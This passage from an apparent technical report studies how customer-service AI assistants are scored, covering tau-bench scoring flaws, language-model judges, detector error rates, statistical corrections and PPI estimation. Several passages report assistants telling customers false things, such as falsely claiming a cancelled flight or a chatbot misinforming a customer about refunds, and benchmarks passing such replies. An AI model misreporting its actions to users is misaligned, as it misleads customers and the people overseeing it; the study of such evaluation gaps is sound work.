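| MCP-Atlas | Language-model judge | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| LiveMCPBench | Language-model judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| All four | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

On τ²-bench, eight of the 11 disagreements were conversations that the experts marked as passes and the benchmark marked as failures. In one, a customer asked to cancel two flight reservations and wanted the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the assistant correctly answered $708. It also made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the right state. It failed only because the text check required "1628", a false total that included the reservations the customer wanted to cancel.

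In the other three disagreements, the benchmark passed conversations that the experts failed. For example, a customer asked to return two orders, and the assistant transferred the customer to a human without processing either return. The database stayed the same, and the scoring did not require either return.

These rates don't show how often false statements go unnoticed. The experts might have passed the lamp conversation too, because they judged whether customers got what they asked for. The τ²-bench figure comes from one model, Kimi K2.6, and others might fail in different ways. Vaghasiya and colleagues list all 112 tasks as retail, although the one about $1,628 concerns flights, so their division by domain may contain errors.

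A Princeton University page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Princeton's cleaned version, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps only the other 26. Some of the removed answer keys required the assistant to cancel flights in violation of the policy. An assistant that truthfully told the customer about the policy would have failed those tasks.

The simulated customer can also cause a wrong verdict. Barres and colleagues found an error rate of 40% for the customer in τ-bench's retail tasks, including 12% critical errors. In their telecom tasks, where the customer's tools limit what it can do, the rates were 16% and 6%.

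### What the current version checks

The current version, τ³-bench, dates from March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*. It has 375 tasks, including the banking tasks from τ-Knowledge. It also adds the spoken tasks of τ-Voice and makes more than 75 corrections to existing tasks. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, states in *𝜏³-Bench* that success in banking depends on whether the assistant made the correct updates to the database, such as opening a dispute or freezing a card.

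Task-success scores can miss false statements, as a sample task in EvalScope's *τ³-bench*, the documentation for a testing toolkit, shows. A customer, Emma Kim, wants to cancel a reservation, which the policy doesn't allow. The task record includes the statement "Agent should refuse to proceed with the cancellation", but the score uses only the database and the required text, and this task has no required text. The assistant therefore passes if the reservation is still in place at the end, even if it falsely told Emma that it had cancelled her flight.

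A language model could judge the conversation against such statements, but many tasks give it little to compare with. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026), which shares its title with a separate study, found that descriptions of expected behaviour in τ³-bench's airline tasks usually give only the final outcome. Most retail tasks have no such description.

### Where leading models stand

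Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, published scores for recent models in October 2026 while building a Japanese version of the benchmark. They also found a flaw in how τ-bench calculates its averages. It treats an empty reply or a badly formed tool call as a technical fault, tries again up to three times, and drops the trial if the fault persists. Yano and colleagues counted these trials as failures instead. The table gives both sets of scores for the English tasks, as percentages averaged over three trials:

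| Model | Airline, standard | Airline, corrected | Retail, standard | Retail, corrected | Telecom, standard | Telecom, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3 | 87.3 | 84.5 | 81.3 | 82.7 | 85.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3 | 87.3 | 84.2 | 80.7 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7 | 86.7 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 99.7 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.3 | 28.7 | 85.3 | 50.9 | 98.7 | 52.0 |

With the standard calculation, the small model Qwen3.5-4B had the best airline score of the 11 models tested, even though half of its airline trials ended in an empty reply. The correction made little difference to the strongest models.

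Claude Fable 5 doesn't appear in the English results, but it had the highest overall score of the proprietary models on the Japanese version, with 90.7% on airline tasks, 84.5% on retail and 99.4% on telecom. The banking tasks were much harder. When Sierra released them, GPT-5.2 had the highest score, at about 25%, but newer models may do better.

The leading models may be close to the highest possible score on the airline tasks. Yano and colleagues repaired six of the 50 tasks because they were unsolvable or had an answer that depended on chance. If a model can pass those six only by luck, its highest reliable score is 88%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.8% on the six original tasks and 77.8% on the repaired Japanese versions. Small differences between leading models therefore mean little, and even a perfect score would not show that their replies were true.

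### Scoring each reply

Acikgoz and colleagues' TD-Eval method judges the statements directly. A language model, GPT-4o by default, receives the customer's request, the earlier conversation, the database result and the assistant's reply. It gives the reply three separate ratings from 1 to 5, for how well it fits the conversation, agrees with the database result and follows the company's policy. The second rating, called backend knowledge consistency, is the closest to a check for KBI. In the T-shirt example, TD-Eval caught the false number.

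To test the method, nine people with graduate-level backgrounds in computer science rated 490 replies from 90 conversations. The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance agreement is equal to one divided by the number of possible ratings. With five ratings, chance agreement is 20%. For backend knowledge consistency, the kappa between TD-Eval and the human raters was 0.50, which corresponds to the same rating for 60% of replies:

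0.20 + 0.50 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.60

The human raters agreed somewhat better with one another. When ten people rated the same five conversations, their kappa for this quality was 0.63, and they gave the same rating about 70% of the time.

Part of this agreement is easy to achieve, since nearly 90% of the ratings in that first round were 4 or 5. If the same was true of the 490 replies, a judge that always gave the more common of those two ratings would match people at least 45% of the time, for a kappa of 0.31. TD-Eval's 0.50 is better, but it doesn't show how well the method finds the few replies with serious errors. Measuring that would require its recall on the replies that people rated 1 or 2.

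Acikgoz and colleagues also compared ratings of whole conversations with the benchmarks' own scores:

| Kappa with human ratings | MultiWOZ | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own success score | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| TD-Eval | 0.59 | 0.42 |

TD-Eval's scores matched human ratings more closely than the benchmarks' own scores did on both benchmarks, but the difference on τ-bench was small and based on only 36 conversations. The comparison may also favour TD-Eval, because the benchmarks' own scores have only two values while the human raters chose among five.

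A high average rating can hide serious errors. On τ-bench, the reasoning model o1 averaged 4.3 for backend knowledge consistency. An assistant could get that average with mostly 4s, some 5s and no serious errors, or with 5s for about 82% of its replies and 1s for the other 18%. The share of replies with low ratings would be more useful to a company than the average because it would distinguish these two cases.

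### Truthful but unhelpful

An assistant can also describe its data accurately and fail to help. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, November 2026) scored accuracy and helpfulness separately. Its benchmark has 2,620 conversations, each with a vague opening request and two follow-up requests. A language model judged whether the assistant met each request in full. It also rated each conversation from 0 to 1 on five qualities, including consistency, which covers whether the assistant's claims agree with its tool outputs.

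| Model | Consistency | Requests met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.924 | 56.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.898 | 69.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.873 | 55.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.866 | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.858 | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.839 | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.837 | 60.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.836 | 67.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini had the best consistency score but the second-worst success rate, while GLM-5.2 had the worst consistency score and the second-best success rate. The rank correlation between consistency and success is about −0.12, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. With only nine models, that is indistinguishable from no relationship. Gholami and colleagues report a correlation of 0.23 between success and the weighted average of all five qualities.

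One explanation is that an assistant has fewer chances to say something false when it does less. GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest tool calls of any model, and it gave up on the request in 6.9% of its final answers. An honest "I couldn't find that" agrees with the tool output but doesn't help the user.

The consistency scores are less certain than the success rates. People agreed with the judge fairly well on success (kappa of 0.68) and less well on the five qualities combined (0.53). Gholami and colleagues don't give a separate kappa for consistency, and all nine models' consistency scores are within 0.09 of one another. The judge, GPT-OSS, was also one of the models compared.

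### The case for outcome scoring

A program can compare two databases in moments, without paying for a language model or a human reviewer, and it gives the same result every time for the same conversation. Scores from language-model judges are less stable. When Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model and tasks, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, though some of that variation came from the tested model behaving differently between runs. TD-Eval seems steadier, since its average ratings barely changed when GPT-4o judged the same replies five times. However, individual ratings can change without moving the average.

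Outcome scoring also catches one of the most harmful kinds of false statement. If the assistant tells the customer that it has cancelled the lamp order but never calls the tool, the database is wrong and the conversation fails. A judge that read only the conversation could easily miss the error. Because the score depends on the database, an assistant also can't raise it by sounding confident or polite.

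The main weakness of checking the database is that it misses false statements that leave no trace there, and customers act on those too. Jake Moffatt bought his Air Canada tickets after a chatbot misinformed him about refunds, and a check of the booking database would have found nothing wrong.

Acikgoz and colleagues recommend using TD-Eval alongside existing measures. Vaghasiya and colleagues built Tool-Veritas, a benchmark in which a program first checks everything it can verify in the final state, and a language model then judges matters such as whether the assistant followed the policy and properly confirmed what it had done. The language model can't overrule a failed check. Experts agreed with 401 of 420 verdicts (95.5%), and in the other 19 the benchmark was too strict. The tasks differed from those in the four benchmarks they audited, so the method alone may not explain the higher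 agreement.

A benchmark that scores both task outcomes and the truth of statements should also report how often both fail in the same conversation. Yu and colleagues report the two rates separately, so after basic training their assistant may have completed the task while saying something false in anywhere from 40 to 57 of the 100 conversations.

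## How can a detector's flags be turned into a reliability figure?

People can't check every reply from an assistant that handles thousands of conversations a day, so a company may want to run a detector over the replies and report the result. Qin and colleagues proposed using their BART detector as an automatic metric. They ran it on replies from four end-to-end assistants (Mem2Seq, GLMP, DF-Net and DDMN) and compared its scores with the contradiction rates that people found. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise together in a straight line, was 0.9.

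With four assistants, the correlation rests on four points. The usual 95% interval for a correlation r from n points is calculated on a transformed scale, where the standard error is 1/√(n − 3), or 1 in this case:

artanh(0.9) ± 1.96 = −0.49 to 3.43

Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from −0.45 to nearly 1. With four points, two unrelated sets of scores would have a correlation of 0.9 or more about one time in 20.

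Even a perfect correlation between reported and true error rates would leave the true rate unknown, because a detector that reported exactly five times the true rate for every assistant would still have a correlation of 1.

### Ranking, estimating and blocking

To rank assistants, a company needs a detector that makes mistakes at similar rates for all of them. To estimate an assistant's error rate, it also needs to know those rates. To block individual replies before customers read them, it needs most flags to be right.

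Two numbers describe a detector's mistakes. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of inconsistent replies that it flags. Specificity is the share of consistent replies that it lets pass. Suppose both are 72%, close to the best accuracy that Qiu and colleagues measured on agents' English trajectories, and that 5% of an assistant's replies are inconsistent. Out of 1,000 replies:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
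|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| Consistent | 266 | 684 | 950 |
| Total | 302 | 698 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 30% of replies, and only 36 of its 302 flags (12%) are correct. Its specificity would have to be 99.6% for 90% of its flags to be correct at the same sensitivity.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what a flag triggers. Passing each flagged reply to an employee would mean 266 unnecessary checks per 1,000 replies. Asking the assistant to try again takes less work, and *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) tested this on τ-bench's retail tasks. A language-model judge reviewed each step taken by GPT-5-mini and could request one retry. Over ten full runs of each version, the only significant improvement in task success was small, and it came when the judge's prompt included 20 critiques that people had confirmed as correct.

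False alarms matter less when ranking assistants. If a second assistant makes errors in 10% of its replies, the same detector flags 32.4% of its replies, compared with 30.2% for the first assistant. The detector ranks the two correctly but shrinks the gap between them from 5 percentage points to 2.2. For the gap to exceed its 95% margin of error, the detector would need to label about 3,400 replies from each assistant, whereas human labellers would need about 210 from each. Since automatic labels are cheap, the detector may still be worth using.

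A detector can rank two assistants in the wrong order if it is more accurate on one than on the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind, with a 95% interval of 7.9 to 17.3. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. More questions would have narrowed the interval without correcting the ranking.

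### Correcting the flagged rate

The flagged rate mixes real errors with false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the detector above, this is (0.302 + 0.72 − 1) / (0.72 + 0.72 − 1) = 0.022 / 0.44, which recovers the true rate of 5%. But the answer changes greatly if the company has measured the detector's accuracy slightly wrong. The table keeps the flagged rate at 30.2%:

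| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 74% | 9.1% |
| 72% | 72% | 5.0% |
| 72% | 70% | 0.5% |
| 72% | 69% | Below zero |
| 62% | 72% | 6.5% |

Raising specificity by two percentage points almost eliminates the errors, while raising sensitivity by ten points makes little difference. Specificity matters more because it applies to the 95% of replies that are consistent.

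Measuring specificity to within two points would take about 1,900 hand-labelled consistent replies. Labelling a random sample of 1,900 replies would give the error rate itself to within about one point, without a detector. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the correction is more precise than a direct count using the same number of labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, their formula implies that both must exceed about 85% for the correction ever to be more precise, and about 96% when the error rate is 5%.

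Some judges meet such conditions on easy material. In tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini met them on the AlpacaEval benchmark, but none of seven judges met them on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a judge with better figures. GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 61/70 (87%) and its specificity 91/94 (97%). If a detector with those results flagged 8% of an assistant's replies, the corrected error rate would be 5.7%. But the specificity was measured on only 94 pairs and could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%, so the error rate could be anywhere from zero to about 8%.

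The study applied these figures to 65,704 pairs, including pairs from two human reviewers, a kind missing from the labelled set. It says the judge's error rates plausibly carry over to these pairs, but this is untested. A similar assumption failed badly in Fiedler's biology test, where using a single measurement of the judge's sensitivity and specificity for both models moved Gemma's estimated deficit from 12.7 points to 33.0, further from the true value.

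The correction can't help if the detector flags nothing, because a flagged rate of zero makes the corrected rate zero or negative, whatever the detector's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed assistant that takes food and drink orders. The assistant's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one test batch, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

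The judge behind that gate wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But the developers had connected the gate only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so no note could make a conversation fail. A company should therefore check which output its reported figure comes from before trying to correct it.

### Labelling replies that the detector passed

The simplest remedy is for people to label a random sample of replies. If they find 20 errors in 400 replies, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 8%. The sample has to include unflagged replies. In the example above, 14 of the 50 errors are among the 698 unflagged replies, so reviewing only flagged replies would miss them.

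*Counsel* shows what a review of flags can and can't measure. Pisupati and colleagues had three language-model judges look for errors in agents' work on τ-bench's retail tasks and on a set of coding tasks. Three data scientists then assessed 1,131 flags. They marked each as right, as right about the location but badly explained, or as a false alarm. On an initial batch that all three labelled, their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The counts for τ-bench are:

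| Judge | Flags | Right | Right place, poor explanation | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 204 | 63% | 26% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 375 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 425 | 34% | 24% | 42% |

Qwen3 had the fewest false alarms, but it found only 182 real errors, compared with 314 for GPT-OSS with high reasoning. A company that chose by precision alone would pick the judge that missed more errors. The reviewers saw only trajectories with at least one flag, so the total number of errors is unknown and neither judge's sensitivity can be calculated.

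According to the paper's summary, the strongest judge reaches about 88% agreement on location and 65% on reasoning, but pooling the counts from both benchmarks gives at most 87% and 60%. A company also can't expect the same precision from its own detector, because the judges had instructions to flag inefficient steps as well as false statements. Inefficient steps are more common, and precision falls as errors become rarer.

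Human reviewers also miss defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei had two people independently label 80 of the ordering assistant's conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one person had missed. A single reviewer's count may therefore be too low, and having a second person label part of the sample would show roughly by how much.

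### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Newer methods use the detector to make estimates from human labels more precise. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), introduced in 2023, people label a random sample of replies. The difference between the share they mark inconsistent and the share the detector flags in that sample is then used to correct the detector's share for the remaining replies. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare PPI with the older correction in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

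Suppose a detector flags 30.2% of 10,000 replies. In a random sample of 400, it flags 31.0%, but people find errors in only 5.5%. The detector has overcounted by 25.5 points, so the estimate for all the replies is:

30.2% − (31.0% − 5.5%) = 4.7%

This needs no separate figures for sensitivity and specificity, but a poor detector adds a lot of noise. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human count and gives the detector a weight, λ:

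estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in sample)

The estimate is ordinary PPI when λ = 1 and ignores the detector when λ = 0. The best λ for the 72% detector is about 0.1, which gives 5.5% + 0.1 × (30.2% − 31.0%) = 5.4%.

The next table compares the methods given 400 human labels, a true error rate of 5% and unlimited automatic labels. The margins are approximate and follow from Chen and colleagues' formulas.

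| Method | 95% margin, sensitivity and specificity 72% | 95% margin, sensitivity 90%, specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.1 points | ±2.1 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | ±10.0 points | ±1.3 points |
| PPI | ±4.6 points | ±1.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.1 points | ±1.1 points |

The weaker detector does not improve the estimate here. PPI++ gives it almost no weight, so it does no harm, but under the other two methods it makes the estimate worse than the human count alone. With the stronger detector, 400 human labels give an estimate as precise as about 1,500 human labels would give alone.

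In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) suggests as a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its labels and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The stronger detector scores 0.73 and the weaker one 0.04. On a balanced benchmark, where half the replies contain errors, the weaker one would score 0.19 and look much more useful than it is.

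Arawjo's software does not calculate anything from fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum is far too low for rare errors. If the true error rate were 5%, a random sample of 15 replies would contain no errors 46% of the time. Arawjo also warns that the correction is still needed when a judge agrees well with people. In one demonstration, a judge with "substantial agreement" produced a highly significant but false result.

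PPI requires the labelled sample to have the same mix of replies as the rest. Lee and colleagues show that the older correction works even when the error rate differs between the two, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A company could then measure sensitivity on a collection with many errors, instead of searching through hundreds of good replies for each bad one. But if those errors were planted and are easier to spot than the assistant's own, the measured sensitivity will be too high.

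Most of these methods assume that earlier results don't influence which items get labelled, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), which extends them to rankings where earlier results do. If a team finds two wrong refunds and then reviews more refunds, the extra reviews may be worthwhile, but the team can't treat those replies as part of a random sample.

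### From replies to conversations

A customer usually reads several replies, so the error rate per conversation is higher than the rate per reply. If 1% of replies are inconsistent and errors are independent, the share of ten-reply conversations with at least one error is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

If errors are independent, an error rate of 5% per reply means that about 40% of ten-reply conversations contain at least one error. However, errors often come in groups, because an assistant that misreads a booking may repeat the mistake in every later reply. At an error rate of 1%, the share of affected conversations could therefore be anywhere from 1%, if every reply in those conversations is wrong, to about 10%, if errors are independent.

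False alarms accumulate in the same way, so the 72% detector could flag at least one reply in 96% of error-free ten-reply conversations.

If people label whole conversations, they can count the affected ones directly, without assuming that errors in different replies are independent. The margin of error should then reflect the number of conversations, not the number of replies, because if errors cluster, 100 conversations of ten replies each contain less information than 1,000 unrelated replies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers, not single pairs of comments, to calculate its intervals.

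### When the detector also trains the assistant

A company with a detector will probably also want to use it to improve the assistant. Once it does, the flagged rate is no longer an independent measure of the assistant's reliability.

The problem is clearest when the detector blocks replies. If the assistant rewrites each flagged reply until the 72%-accurate detector passes it, the flagged rate among replies customers receive falls from 30% to zero. But the true error rate falls only from 5% to 2% if the rewrites are no better than first attempts, since 14 of every 698 replies that pass are wrong. The correction converts the flagged rate of zero into an estimated error rate of −64%.

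Training has a subtler effect, because it can remove the errors that the detector catches and leave the rest. In the example, the detector catches errors in 3.6% of all replies and misses errors in 1.4%. If training removes 90% of the errors it catches and none of those it misses, the error rate falls to 1.8%. The detector now catches only about 20% of the remaining errors, so the company's old sensitivity figure of 72% is wrong, although the detector is unchanged.

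Gao and colleagues' customer-service judge can't show whether this happens in practice, because it was used both to train the assistant and to measure the result. Measures not used in training give better evidence. *Enhancing Goal-oriented Proactive Dialogue Systems via Consistency Reflection and Correction* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that steer a conversation towards a goal, such as recommending a film. GPT-4o labelled inconsistencies in the assistants' replies and suggested corrections, and the assistants were trained on both.

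The main results come from comparing the replies with reference answers and known facts, and from checking whether the conversation reached its goal, so they don't depend on GPT-4o's judgments. For one assistant built on Llama 3, the F1 for facts rose from 51.1 to 56.9 and the success rate from 60.7% to 75.0% on a Chinese dataset. The training therefore did more than teach the assistant to produce replies that GPT-4o judges favorably. But these measures don't count contradictions, so they can't show how many inconsistent replies remained.

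A second detector that was not used in training can serve as a check, although it may miss the same errors as the first if both use similar models. Having people label a fresh random sample of the trained assistant's replies avoids this problem. It also gives the detector's new sensitivity and specificity, though a rare type of error may need a large sample.

### Reliability beyond the error rate

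An error rate covers only part of what makes an assistant reliable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and measure them with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | What it measures | Example of a metric |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs turn out alike | Outcomes of the same task over five runs |
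| Robustness | Whether performance survives changed conditions | Success after someone rewords the request, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Whether the assistant's confidence matches its results | Gap between stated confidence and actual success |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how badly | Share of tasks without a violation |

"Consistency" here means how uniform an assistant's outcomes are across repeated attempts at a task, not whether its replies agree with the records. For a task with success rate p, the outcome score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the assistant always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An assistant that gives every customer the same wrong refund policy could therefore be perfectly consistent. Pass^k, in contrast, is high only when the assistant succeeds repeatedly.

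A detector's flags fit most naturally under safety. For τ-bench, a language model looked for four kinds of violation, including wrong charges or refunds, which were the most common. The safety score combines how often violations happen with how severe they are:

safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An assistant with minor violations in 10% of tasks scores 0.975, and so does one with serious violations in 2.5%. A company should therefore report the rate for each level of severity separately, so that it can tell the two apart. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare but disastrous failures.

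Companies could measure false statements along the other dimensions too. They could run the same request five times to see whether an error recurs, reword the request, or deliberately make a tool fail, as Rabanser and colleagues did with a probability of 20%. Such tests can reveal problems that a single error rate doesn't show, such as an assistant becoming inaccurate when a lookup fails. Across 15 models released over about two years, Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability had improved much less than task success.

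The use of a language-model judge for safety is an acknowledged limitation, and it is a serious one because violations are rare. Suppose serious violations occur in 0.1% of conversations, and a judge catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations (a specificity of 99%). Only about one flag in 11 would be correct. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, people would have to check about 3,000 random conversations and find no serious violations.
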